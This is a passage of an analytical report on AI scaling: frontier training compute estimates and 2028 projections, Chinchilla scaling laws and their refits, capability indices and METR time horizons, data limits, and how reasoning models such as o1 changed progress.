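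Hardware also limited model size, at least in 2024. To answer quickly, a model has to fit into the memory of a few closely connected chips. Nesov calculated that two H100 servers could hold a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters, while the training systems of early 2024 had enough compute to justify one of about 4.2 trillion. Nvidia's GB200 racks, which became common during 2025, have more than 20 times the memory of an H100 server. The memory limit is therefore a much better explanation for small models in 2024 than for small training runs in 2026.

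By 2026 a model with many parameters could be trained with relatively little compute. Nesov's revised guess is that the Opus 4 models have about 3.6 trillion parameters, twice as many as GPT-4, of which only 450 billion are active for each token. He assumes 60 training tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in total. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, so the run comes to 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below Kaplan's threshold, although the model is too big for 2024 hardware to serve quickly.

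Reinforcement learning gave companies a way to improve their models with less compute than a bigger pretraining run. In its estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company's first reasoning models started from GPT-4o or its smaller version, and that reinforcement learning added 1 to 30 per cent to the compute. Even at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, such a model took about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Radar Digital reports that o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scores 137. The two scores come from different test set-ups, and OpenAI may have used more reinforcement learning for o3 than for earlier reasoning models. Still, a gap of this kind gives a company good reason to spend money on something other than a bigger pretraining run.

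OpenAI seems to have drawn that conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much as the one before.

User demand raises the opportunity cost of a large training run, because chips used for four months of pretraining bring in no revenue during that time. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had more customers than they could comfortably serve. Experiments also require the same chips, and a researcher can argue that a thousand small tests will improve the next model more than a larger final run.

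The outlook for 2028 depends partly on how much each of these reasons contributed. If companies kept their training runs small because chips were scarce, new data centres will allow larger ones. If reinforcement learning and better methods simply gave more improvement for the money, extra chips may go to experiments and users until those gains begin to run out. The evidence from OpenAI favours the second explanation for 2025, since the company's compute grew about fourfold during the year and it still used less compute to make GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Scarcity probably mattered more in 2026, when demand surged.

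### Room for a sudden increase

Small runs also leave room for a large increase later. Writing about GPT-5, Epoch AI argued that the supply of compute was growing faster than the size of training runs, so scaling "could come back with a vengeance".

Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its compute quadruples in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's expectations, it will have about four million. A fifth of those, running at 40 per cent of top speed for four months, would perform about 3.3 × 10^27 operations. A training run of that size would use more than 30 times the figure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, and it would require no further construction.

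These chips are already in use, however, so Anthropic would have to take them from paying customers or its own researchers. At its current spending of about $40 billion a year, a fifth of its compute for four months costs about $2.7 billion. Anthropic may well decide this is worthwhile, especially if a larger model can then teach many smaller ones, but it could also wait. A forecaster who knows exactly how many chips Anthropic has still has to guess what it will choose.

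The first test is likely to be Anthropic's next pretraining run, which it has postponed for at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that the run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be about five times the compute used in the run for Fable 5.0.

### A projection for 2028

Earlier in 2026, Nesov projected that the largest model of 2028 would take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP of pretraining. He assumed that:

- a leading company has about 10 GW of its own computing capacity at the end of 2027, apart from what cloud companies use to serve its models
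- it gives 3 GW of this to pretraining a single model, on about 2.5 million processors of Nvidia's Blackwell generation
- the run lasts three months at 40 per cent of top speed
- the company trains in 8-bit numbers

He expected such a model to have about 240 trillion parameters and to use 7.9 trillion of them for each token. Companies would need large numbers of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra racks by 2028 to serve it. He also expected the training run to need several times more text than exists, which would make part of the extra compute less useful.

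The assumption about capacity is reasonable. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 matches it, and Anthropic would reach it from 1.4 GW by growing 2.7-fold a year, slightly below the recent pace. Whether labs will train in 8-bit numbers is uncertain, because Nesov no longer thinks Anthropic trained its 2026 models that way. 8-bit training should become more attractive with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

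Nesov's assumption that the 2028 training run will use 3 GW is much harder to defend. To train Fable 5.0 with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, Anthropic would have needed fewer than 100,000 H100s, which draw about 150 megawatts. That is about a tenth of its estimated capacity at the end of 2025, whereas Nesov's 2028 projection assumes three tenths. A 2028 run using a tenth of 10 GW and 16-bit numbers would come to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Starting instead from his new guess for January 2027 and keeping the 3.3-fold growth he originally expected between the 2027 and 2028 models gives 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

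Both results are several times smaller than the original 2 × 10^28, but the expected growth has hardly changed. Nesov first projected that the largest model of 2028 would take about 15 times as much pretraining compute as the largest of 2026. The updated figures are about 11 and 17 times his guess for Fable 5.0. A forecaster can be badly wrong about how much compute today's models took and still be right about its growth, if companies keep giving the same share of their chips to their largest run.

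Between GPT-4.5 and Fable 5.0, the share of AI companies' computing capacity used for the largest training run fell, because the largest known or estimated runs stayed near 3 × 10^26 FLOP while capacity multiplied. If that happened again, the biggest run of 2028 would be no larger than that of 2026. With the same data centres, a company that committed 3 GW to one model, as Nesov originally assumed, would reach 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, more than 30 times as much.

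## From training compute to measured capability

Researchers can predict fairly precisely how a larger training run will affect pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69 and 10 per cent gives 2.3. Researchers average this over a large sample of text.

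Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. Their sum is the reducible loss. A and B set how large the two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

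A company with a fixed compute budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. At six operations per parameter per token, C = 6ND, so a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. At the best split, the loss saved by making the model slightly larger exactly equals the loss added by cutting the text. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Together with C = 6ND, this means that the best N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Substituting both into the original formula makes the two terms shrink at the same rate:

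L = E + K/C^k, where k = ab/(a+b)

With the published exponents, the constant k is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore divides the reducible loss by 10^0.154, or about 1.42, which is a fall of about 30 per cent. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, points out that such a law relates changes in loss to changes in compute. It does not tie any absolute amount of compute to a level of capability.

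Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. GPT-3, for example, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Researchers have since called the formula the Chinchilla law.

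### What later fits changed

The 2022 exponents are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13 per cent. The original paper contained a clue, since the fitted formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's two other methods were consistent with the 20 used for Chinchilla.

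The corrected exponents are a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, so k is 0.178 and ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 per cent. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. Ten times the compute would lower that only to 1.92, and halving the reducible part would take almost 50 times the compute.

The formula also treats the effects of model size and amount of text as independent, which is not quite right. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the separate terms imply. On the team's own training runs, raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power cut the error for the largest held-out models from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. On another team's runs, the error fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. The correction matters most when a model is very large or very small for its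 data.

Curves that fit the same training runs equally well can give very different forecasts for larger runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still differed 75-fold.

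This is a limited problem for a two-year forecast. The curve is so flat that a large disagreement about compute corresponds to a small one about loss, and the extrapolation from today's largest runs to those of 2028 is only perhaps 10- to 30-fold. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the curve in reverse to estimate how much compute a particular target will need.

### From loss to abilities

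People use models for tasks such as fixing a bug or summarising a contract, but they cannot tell from a fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.92 which of these tasks a model will newly be able to do.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On others, performance got worse, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. Small changes in set-up could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, one research team found a clean trend and another found an erratic one. The second team gave its models fewer answers to choose from, among other differences.

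Some of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds on about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8^10), but at 95 per cent per digit it succeeds on about 60 per cent. A steady improvement in per-digit accuracy can therefore appear as a sudden jump in the score. Lourie and colleagues accept that a different metric can sometimes remove a jump, but cite other work in which jumps remained.

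Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found jumps in capability that were not caused by the scoring method. They studied small models of five sizes, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a list of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. Each successful model went abruptly from giving the right number almost no probability to predicting it. The point in training when this happened varied between runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. At each size from 160 million parameters up, all ten runs succeeded.

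The researchers traced the jump to attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use. By the time the model succeeded, parts of it had learned to look back to where the same number had appeared before. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task. Two runs with the same size, data and compute can therefore differ in what they can do. These models are thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and larger ones learned the skill more reliably, so chance may matter less at the frontier for simple skills. It could still matter for skills that frontier models can only just learn.

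Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. But companies change their pretraining data with almost every generation. When an outsider compares the losses of two companies' models, the difference may mostly reflect the text used rather than the models' capabilities.

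### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who wants to skip loss can relate compute directly to test results. One obstacle is that benchmarks wear out: a test hard enough for a 2025 model would have given every 2022 model a score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by using models that have taken several tests to link the tests to one another. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability number and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

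expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model that is one unit more capable should score 73 per cent, and a model that is two units more capable should score 88 per cent. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The December 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses the same method with different units.

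The fit uses no information about compute, so it doesn't assume any relation between compute and capability. To isolate the effect of compute, Epoch AI looked at families of models that a company had trained with the same methods and data. It found enough results for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. For each family, it fitted a straight line to capability against the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute added 0.28 units of capability in the Llama 3.1 family and 0.46 in Llama 2. The average across the three families was 0.39.

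Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. With unchanged methods, ten times the compute would therefore add about as much capability as eight months of recent progress, and thirty times the compute about as much as a year. A company that made its largest training run thirty times bigger by 2028 and improved nothing else would gain in two years roughly what the frontier used to gain in one. The slope relating compute to capability is based on twelve models from one company, none of them a reasoning model, which is weak evidence for a general relationship.

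The index also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models do better than their capability number predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The index probably overstates how hard the newest tests are, because few models have done well on them yet. Epoch AI also uses many scores that other organisations measured with different prompts and tools.

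### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. It gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Then it has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

The horizon is the task length, measured by how long people need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself may finish in minutes. A model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 should complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour ones. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do a day's work in any job, because METR's tasks have clear goals and most jobs involve colleagues, interruptions and changing instructions.

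Epoch AI found that its capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Its conversion formula can be used to express extra compute in all three measures.

| Training compute, same methods | Fall in reducible loss | Rise in capability score | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18% | 0.13–0.22 | 1.6- to 2.2-fold |
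| 10 times | 34% | 0.28–0.46 | 2.8- to 5.5-fold |
| 30 times | 45% | 0.41–0.68 | 4.5- to 12-fold |

The ranges reflect only the differences between the Llama families. The last column is the least certain because Epoch AI fitted the conversion across models that differed in methods as well as compute. A gain from compute alone might lengthen the horizon by a different amount.

Public data are too sparse to check this directly. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collects records for 62 AI systems, only seven of which have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have compute estimates but no horizons. Most of the closed models, including all those from 2026, have no compute estimate. The sample does not cover every system, but the missing data are those a compute-based forecast most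 needs.

### Whether the units mean anything

A basic objection to both scales is that their units come from the modelling and not from AI. Nobody has shown that going from 1.6 to 2.1 on the capability scale is as much improvement as going from 2.1 to 2.6. Epoch AI's S-shaped curve makes the intervals equal by assumption, and another curve that fitted the scores equally well would space the models differently. Costa gives the example of six models tested on both MMLU, a knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the scale that Epoch AI's curve implies, differences between the models were about the same size on both tests (a ratio of 0.98), but in raw percentage points they were 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro.

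Measuring capability in hours raises a similar problem, though hours look more solid. If a model's horizon goes from four hours to ten, the six-hour gain is larger than all previous AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, an ordinary step. Which description is right depends on whether a task that takes a person twice as long is twice as hard, or harder by a fixed amount. The measure also changes when METR changes its tasks. Costa compared seven models on two versions of the test and found that a doubling on the older version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6.

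Defenders of the scales can reply that a forecast only needs a number that predicts other results, not a true unit of intelligence. The capability score predicts time horizons and most individual benchmarks. A forecaster can also measure progress by how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new model. Stretching or squeezing the capability scale does not change that amount, provided someone has trained a model that good with the old methods.

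The reply works for ranking models and forecasting particular test results, but not for claims about speed, such as the apparent acceleration since 2024, because those depend on how the scale spaces its units. Agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence than it seems, because designers of both kinds of test choose tasks that distinguish between the models available at the time.

### Running out of text

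The Chinchilla law assumes that a company can always find more text. Bryant (2026) notes in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the law counts a token the same whether the model sees it for the first time or the tenth, and that the law cannot represent overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

Repeating training text helps up to a point. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov reviews the evidence and concludes that training on the same text about five times is nearly as good as having five times as much text, and that up to 15 repetitions are somewhat useful. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a common model in which each further pass adds less and the total value of a text approaches a limit.

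Larger models stop improving after fewer passes over the same text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), researchers trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion parameters did so after fewer than four. Further training increased the loss.

Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, worsen the shortage because each part of the model learns from only a fraction of the text. Nesov cites measurements in which a model with one parameter in eight active needed about three times as much text per active parameter as an ordinary model for the best results, and a model with one in 32 active needed six times as much. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for its largest Llama 3 model, which is not sparse, so a model with one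 parameter in 32 active might need 240 per active parameter.

In his 2026 projection, Nesov applied this ratio to a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. The ideal model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on about 900 trillion tokens. He assumed that a company could collect 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text, which is 4.5 times fewer than the ideal. He expected companies to make up for this by training on the data about twice and roughly doubling the number of active parameters.

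The corrected Chinchilla exponents give a rough upper estimate of how much such a shortage would raise loss. If the company never repeated any text and spent the leftover compute on a model 4.5 times larger, the formula's text term would grow by 73 per cent and its size term would shrink by 41 per cent. Reducible loss would end up about 15 per cent higher, the same as losing roughly half the compute. That effect is substantial but small beside a fifteenfold increase, and repeating text would reduce it. The estimate is rough because the formula is least accurate for models this large relative to their training text, and because Hoffmann and colleagues did not fit it to sparse models.

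A smaller run of 3 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which recent practice suggests for 2028, would need 350 to 450 trillion tokens at the same ratio. Two passes through Nesov's 200 trillion tokens would nearly cover that. Text is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on AI progress before the end of 2028, unless a company puts an unusually large share of its chips into one model. Text could become the main limit soon after. In his 2025 post, Nesov considered a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes through 100 trillion.

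The most serious doubt is whether repeating data still helps at this scale. The experiments behind the five-pass rule used less than a trillion tokens. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that much larger collections may already repeat the same content in different words. A model that has seen twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation may learn little physics from another pass over them.

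Other media can fill some of the gap, and they already make up about half of Nesov's 200 trillion tokens. Video is plentiful but much harder to predict than text. The next token in a text is one of perhaps 65,000 possibilities, whereas the next video frame could vary in countless ways, most of them irrelevant to what is happening. It is still unclear how much training on video improves a model's reasoning or programming.

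Synthetic data has to be better than another pass through good text, which is difficult to achieve. In one experiment mentioned in the discussion of Nesov's post, two passes through the better half of a collection beat one pass through all of it. Synthetic data probably helps most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer before a model trains on it. It is less promising for rare facts, because a model cannot generate facts it never learned. Producing synthetic data also takes inference compute, so a company that uses it to partly make up for a shortage of text needs more chips.

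### What compute alone can predict

Compute predicts average scores well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a forecast for a model that researchers had left out of their fits. For each of 17 tasks, they used compute to predict the probability the model would give to the right answers, converted that to accuracy, and averaged the results. They predicted an average of 0.384 and measured 0.387. Averaging helps because errors on single tasks partly cancel. If a hundred abilities each appear suddenly but at different times, their average still rises smoothly.

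Training compute also gives a fair idea of what the best models at each compute level can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that only the top 2 per cent exceed at each level of pretraining compute. These estimates, fitted on older models, held for newer ones to within about two percentage points on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding them with the same compute. The test covered only the range of compute that both groups shared, so it supports forecasts about later models trained with similar compute more than forecasts about models trained with more.

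Individual abilities are much harder to predict than loss, especially before any model has them. The corrected Chinchilla law can give a reasonable estimate of the loss of a model trained with 10^28 FLOP, but it can't predict whether that model will design a working drug or run a company's accounts for a month without a serious mistake.

Economic value depends even less directly on compute than measured capability does. It also depends on how reliable and cheap a model is, what products companies build around it and how quickly customers change the way they work. A forecaster looking only at the size of training runs would have had no reason to expect OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to more than triple within eight months of 2026.

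## What reasoning models such as o1 changed

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full model that December. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, its successor o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came only from training stages after pretraining. A forecaster who looked only at the size of pretraining runs would have had no reason to expect any of these models to be much better than GPT-4o.

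### How a company trains a reasoning model

OpenAI has published few details of o1's training. Much of what outsiders know comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described how it trained R1, a model with similar scores. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The company starts with a pretrained model, often after training it briefly on examples of good worked solutions.
2. It collects problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known numerical answer or programming tasks with tests.
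3. The model writes several attempts at each problem. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
4. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
5. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The cycle then starts again with other problems.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, for an average reward of 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its reward minus the average, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The company therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and it needs harder ones as the model improves.

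In this basic version, nobody grades the individual reasoning steps. But attempts in which the model splits a problem into parts, checks a result or abandons a bad approach tend to succeed more often, so training makes these behaviors more common. They also take more tokens, so chains of thought tend to get longer during training.

The compute used for reinforcement learning varies widely between models. For Phi-4-reasoning, a small model, Microsoft ran 90 rounds with 64 problems each and eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI assumed about 10,000 tokens per attempt, or 460 million in total. With 14 billion parameters and six operations per parameter per token, that is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the model. DeepSeek used far more for R1, about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This cost around $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining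 the model R1 started from.

### Better reasoning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning helps a model use a fixed number of tokens better, because the model wastes fewer on false starts and checks more of the steps where mistakes are likely. It also helps the model make use of many more tokens, whereas a model without this training would soon start to repeat itself.

Only the longer answers require extra compute each time someone uses the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so writing 15,000 tokens before answering takes a model roughly 30 times as much inference compute as writing 500.

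To separate the gains from longer reasoning and from better use of each token, researchers can compare a model before and after reinforcement learning at the same token limit, and then raise the limit. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, analysed published results this way and found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning. In one of his examples, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens, which contributed much more than its better use of each token.

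OpenAI published two charts with o1 that plot its scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, against compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase. That increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

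Neither training nor extra tokens accounts for a fixed share of the gain, because each depends on the other. Extra tokens help much less if the model has not learned to use them, and training helps much less if the model has to answer briefly.

### Same pretraining loss, different abilities

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's figures and compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows the losses and the scores on Anthropic's index that 机器之心 reports, and scores from Epoch AI's public index.

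| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

Both reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index, and o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o. Someone who knew only the losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 first and expected the other three models to be almost equally capable. A forecast based on pretraining compute would also have favored GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took at least five times as much as GPT-4o. The result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests, because GPT-4.5 also scores below o1 on Epoch AI's index, and their uncertainty ranges (131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 140 to 144 for o1) do not overlap.

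The Llama comparison in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much pretraining compute OpenAI saved. With unchanged methods, ten times the compute adds about nine points on Epoch AI's public index. The full o1 scored 14 points more than the original GPT-4o, so OpenAI would have needed around 35 times the training compute to match that gain by scaling alone. Even with the steepest of the three Llama slopes, it would have needed about 20 times. Reinforcement learning probably added no more than 30 per cent to o1's training compute, although users had to pay for its longer answers.

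Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The larger increase came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. The smaller increase from 3.5 to 3.6 shows that companies could also improve a model after pretraining without teaching it to reason at length.

Pachocki nevertheless considers pretraining the main source of a model's intelligence, and argues that the other techniques mostly make use of what it has produced. The four OpenAI models are compatible with this view. Reinforcement learning can only reward right answers that a model sometimes finds, so it has few to reward when the pretrained model is weak. GPT-4o may have had much of the ability that o1 later showed.

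Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress is not explained by lower pretraining loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the trend (with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent) came from something other than lower loss. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code or on ordinary web text.

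The share could be different at the leading companies, which have no stronger model to copy. Developers of open-weight models can train on reasoning written by stronger models, which improves their scores without lowering their pretraining loss.

### New algorithm or new use for compute

If we count only training compute, o1 was an algorithmic advance. OpenAI took an existing model, trained it a little more with a different method and got a gain that would otherwise have required a training run many times larger. That is evidence against the claim that extra compute produces most of the improvement.

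If we count all compute, o1 looks more like a new way to use it. Before o1, users could not reliably get a much better answer by having a model generate 30 times as many tokens. After o1, a company with more chips could do more reinforcement learning and let its models reason for longer. On this view, o1 made planned data centres more valuable, and the later gains depended on having chips to run the new method.

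A lack of new chips would have limited the use of reasoning models much more than their development. If OpenAI had received no new chips after September 2024, it could still have trained o1, and probably o3, because reinforcement learning was a small part of its training compute. But it would have struggled to offer long reasoning to hundreds of millions of users.

The step from GPT-4o to o1 is therefore best described as algorithmic. The step from o1 to o3 owes more to compute, since OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much as o1. Epoch AI takes this to mean reinforcement learning compute, but acknowledges that better data and algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models.

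The choice of label matters less for forecasting. In early 2024, a forecaster could not have predicted from any list of data centres that a new training method would arrive that year, or that it would need so little additional training compute. After o1 appeared, forecasters could at least ask how far companies could scale the method.

### The acceleration of 2024

Capability scores began rising faster in 2024, but the estimated date depends on how researchers fit the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the best capability score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. It also found that METR's time horizons grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024. With that increase, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every five.

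April 2024 is five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The statistical method may explain part of this gap. When scores jump because a new kind of model appears, the best-fitting line with a single bend starts to steepen before the jump. Epoch AI also drew a separate line through the best reasoning models since September 2024. That line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length.

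Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible trends on four measures of capability. The trends ranged from a single straight line to a curve that would reach infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each trend to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, compared the prediction with the actual scores, and repeated this with more data. This method favours curves that forecast well, because a very flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict the next ones badly.

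Three of the measures showed clear acceleration: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves with steadily increasing growth also predicted individual measures well, so these results do not rule out further acceleration.

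The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have trained their models much less for this situation than for ordinary programming and mathematics. But WeirdML covers only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

All three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Models may have improved less at legal or managerial work than the index suggests.

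The acceleration also came from one company at first. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models account for the change in 2024, while Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025. If a general increase in computing power had caused the acceleration, we would expect several companies to speed up at about the same time. The pattern better fits a new method that one company used first.

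### How far the method can scale

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI had increased it tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. Companies could make such jumps because they started from so little. If o1 took about as much reinforcement learning compute as R1, it used around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest training runs exceeded 10^26. Growing from o1's level to 10^26 would take slightly more than two tenfold increases, or about nine months at one every four months.

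After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year. Growth would slow from three factors of ten a year (tenfold every four months) to about 0.6 of a factor of ten. The available charts suggest that each factor of ten adds roughly the same number of points on a mathematics test. If so, the yearly gain from additional reinforcement learning would fall by 80 per cent.

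Epoch AI listed other possible limits. Companies might run out of suitable problems, and skills learned in mathematics and code might not carry over to work that is hard to grade. Companies might also have to spend heavily on experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. But progress could continue after compute growth slowed if most of it had come from better methods.

Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion later in 2025. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he argues that companies had made little progress in scaling pretraining since GPT-4 and had turned to reinforcement learning, which he considers a poor substitute because it gives the model so little information. In pretraining, the text supplies a correct answer for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

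Ord based his estimate of the compute required on the AIME charts. At the slopes they show, raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, which is twice as many factors of ten. Earlier research suggests that matching the gain from the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between early GPT generations takes roughly 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord concluded that matching it through reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase.

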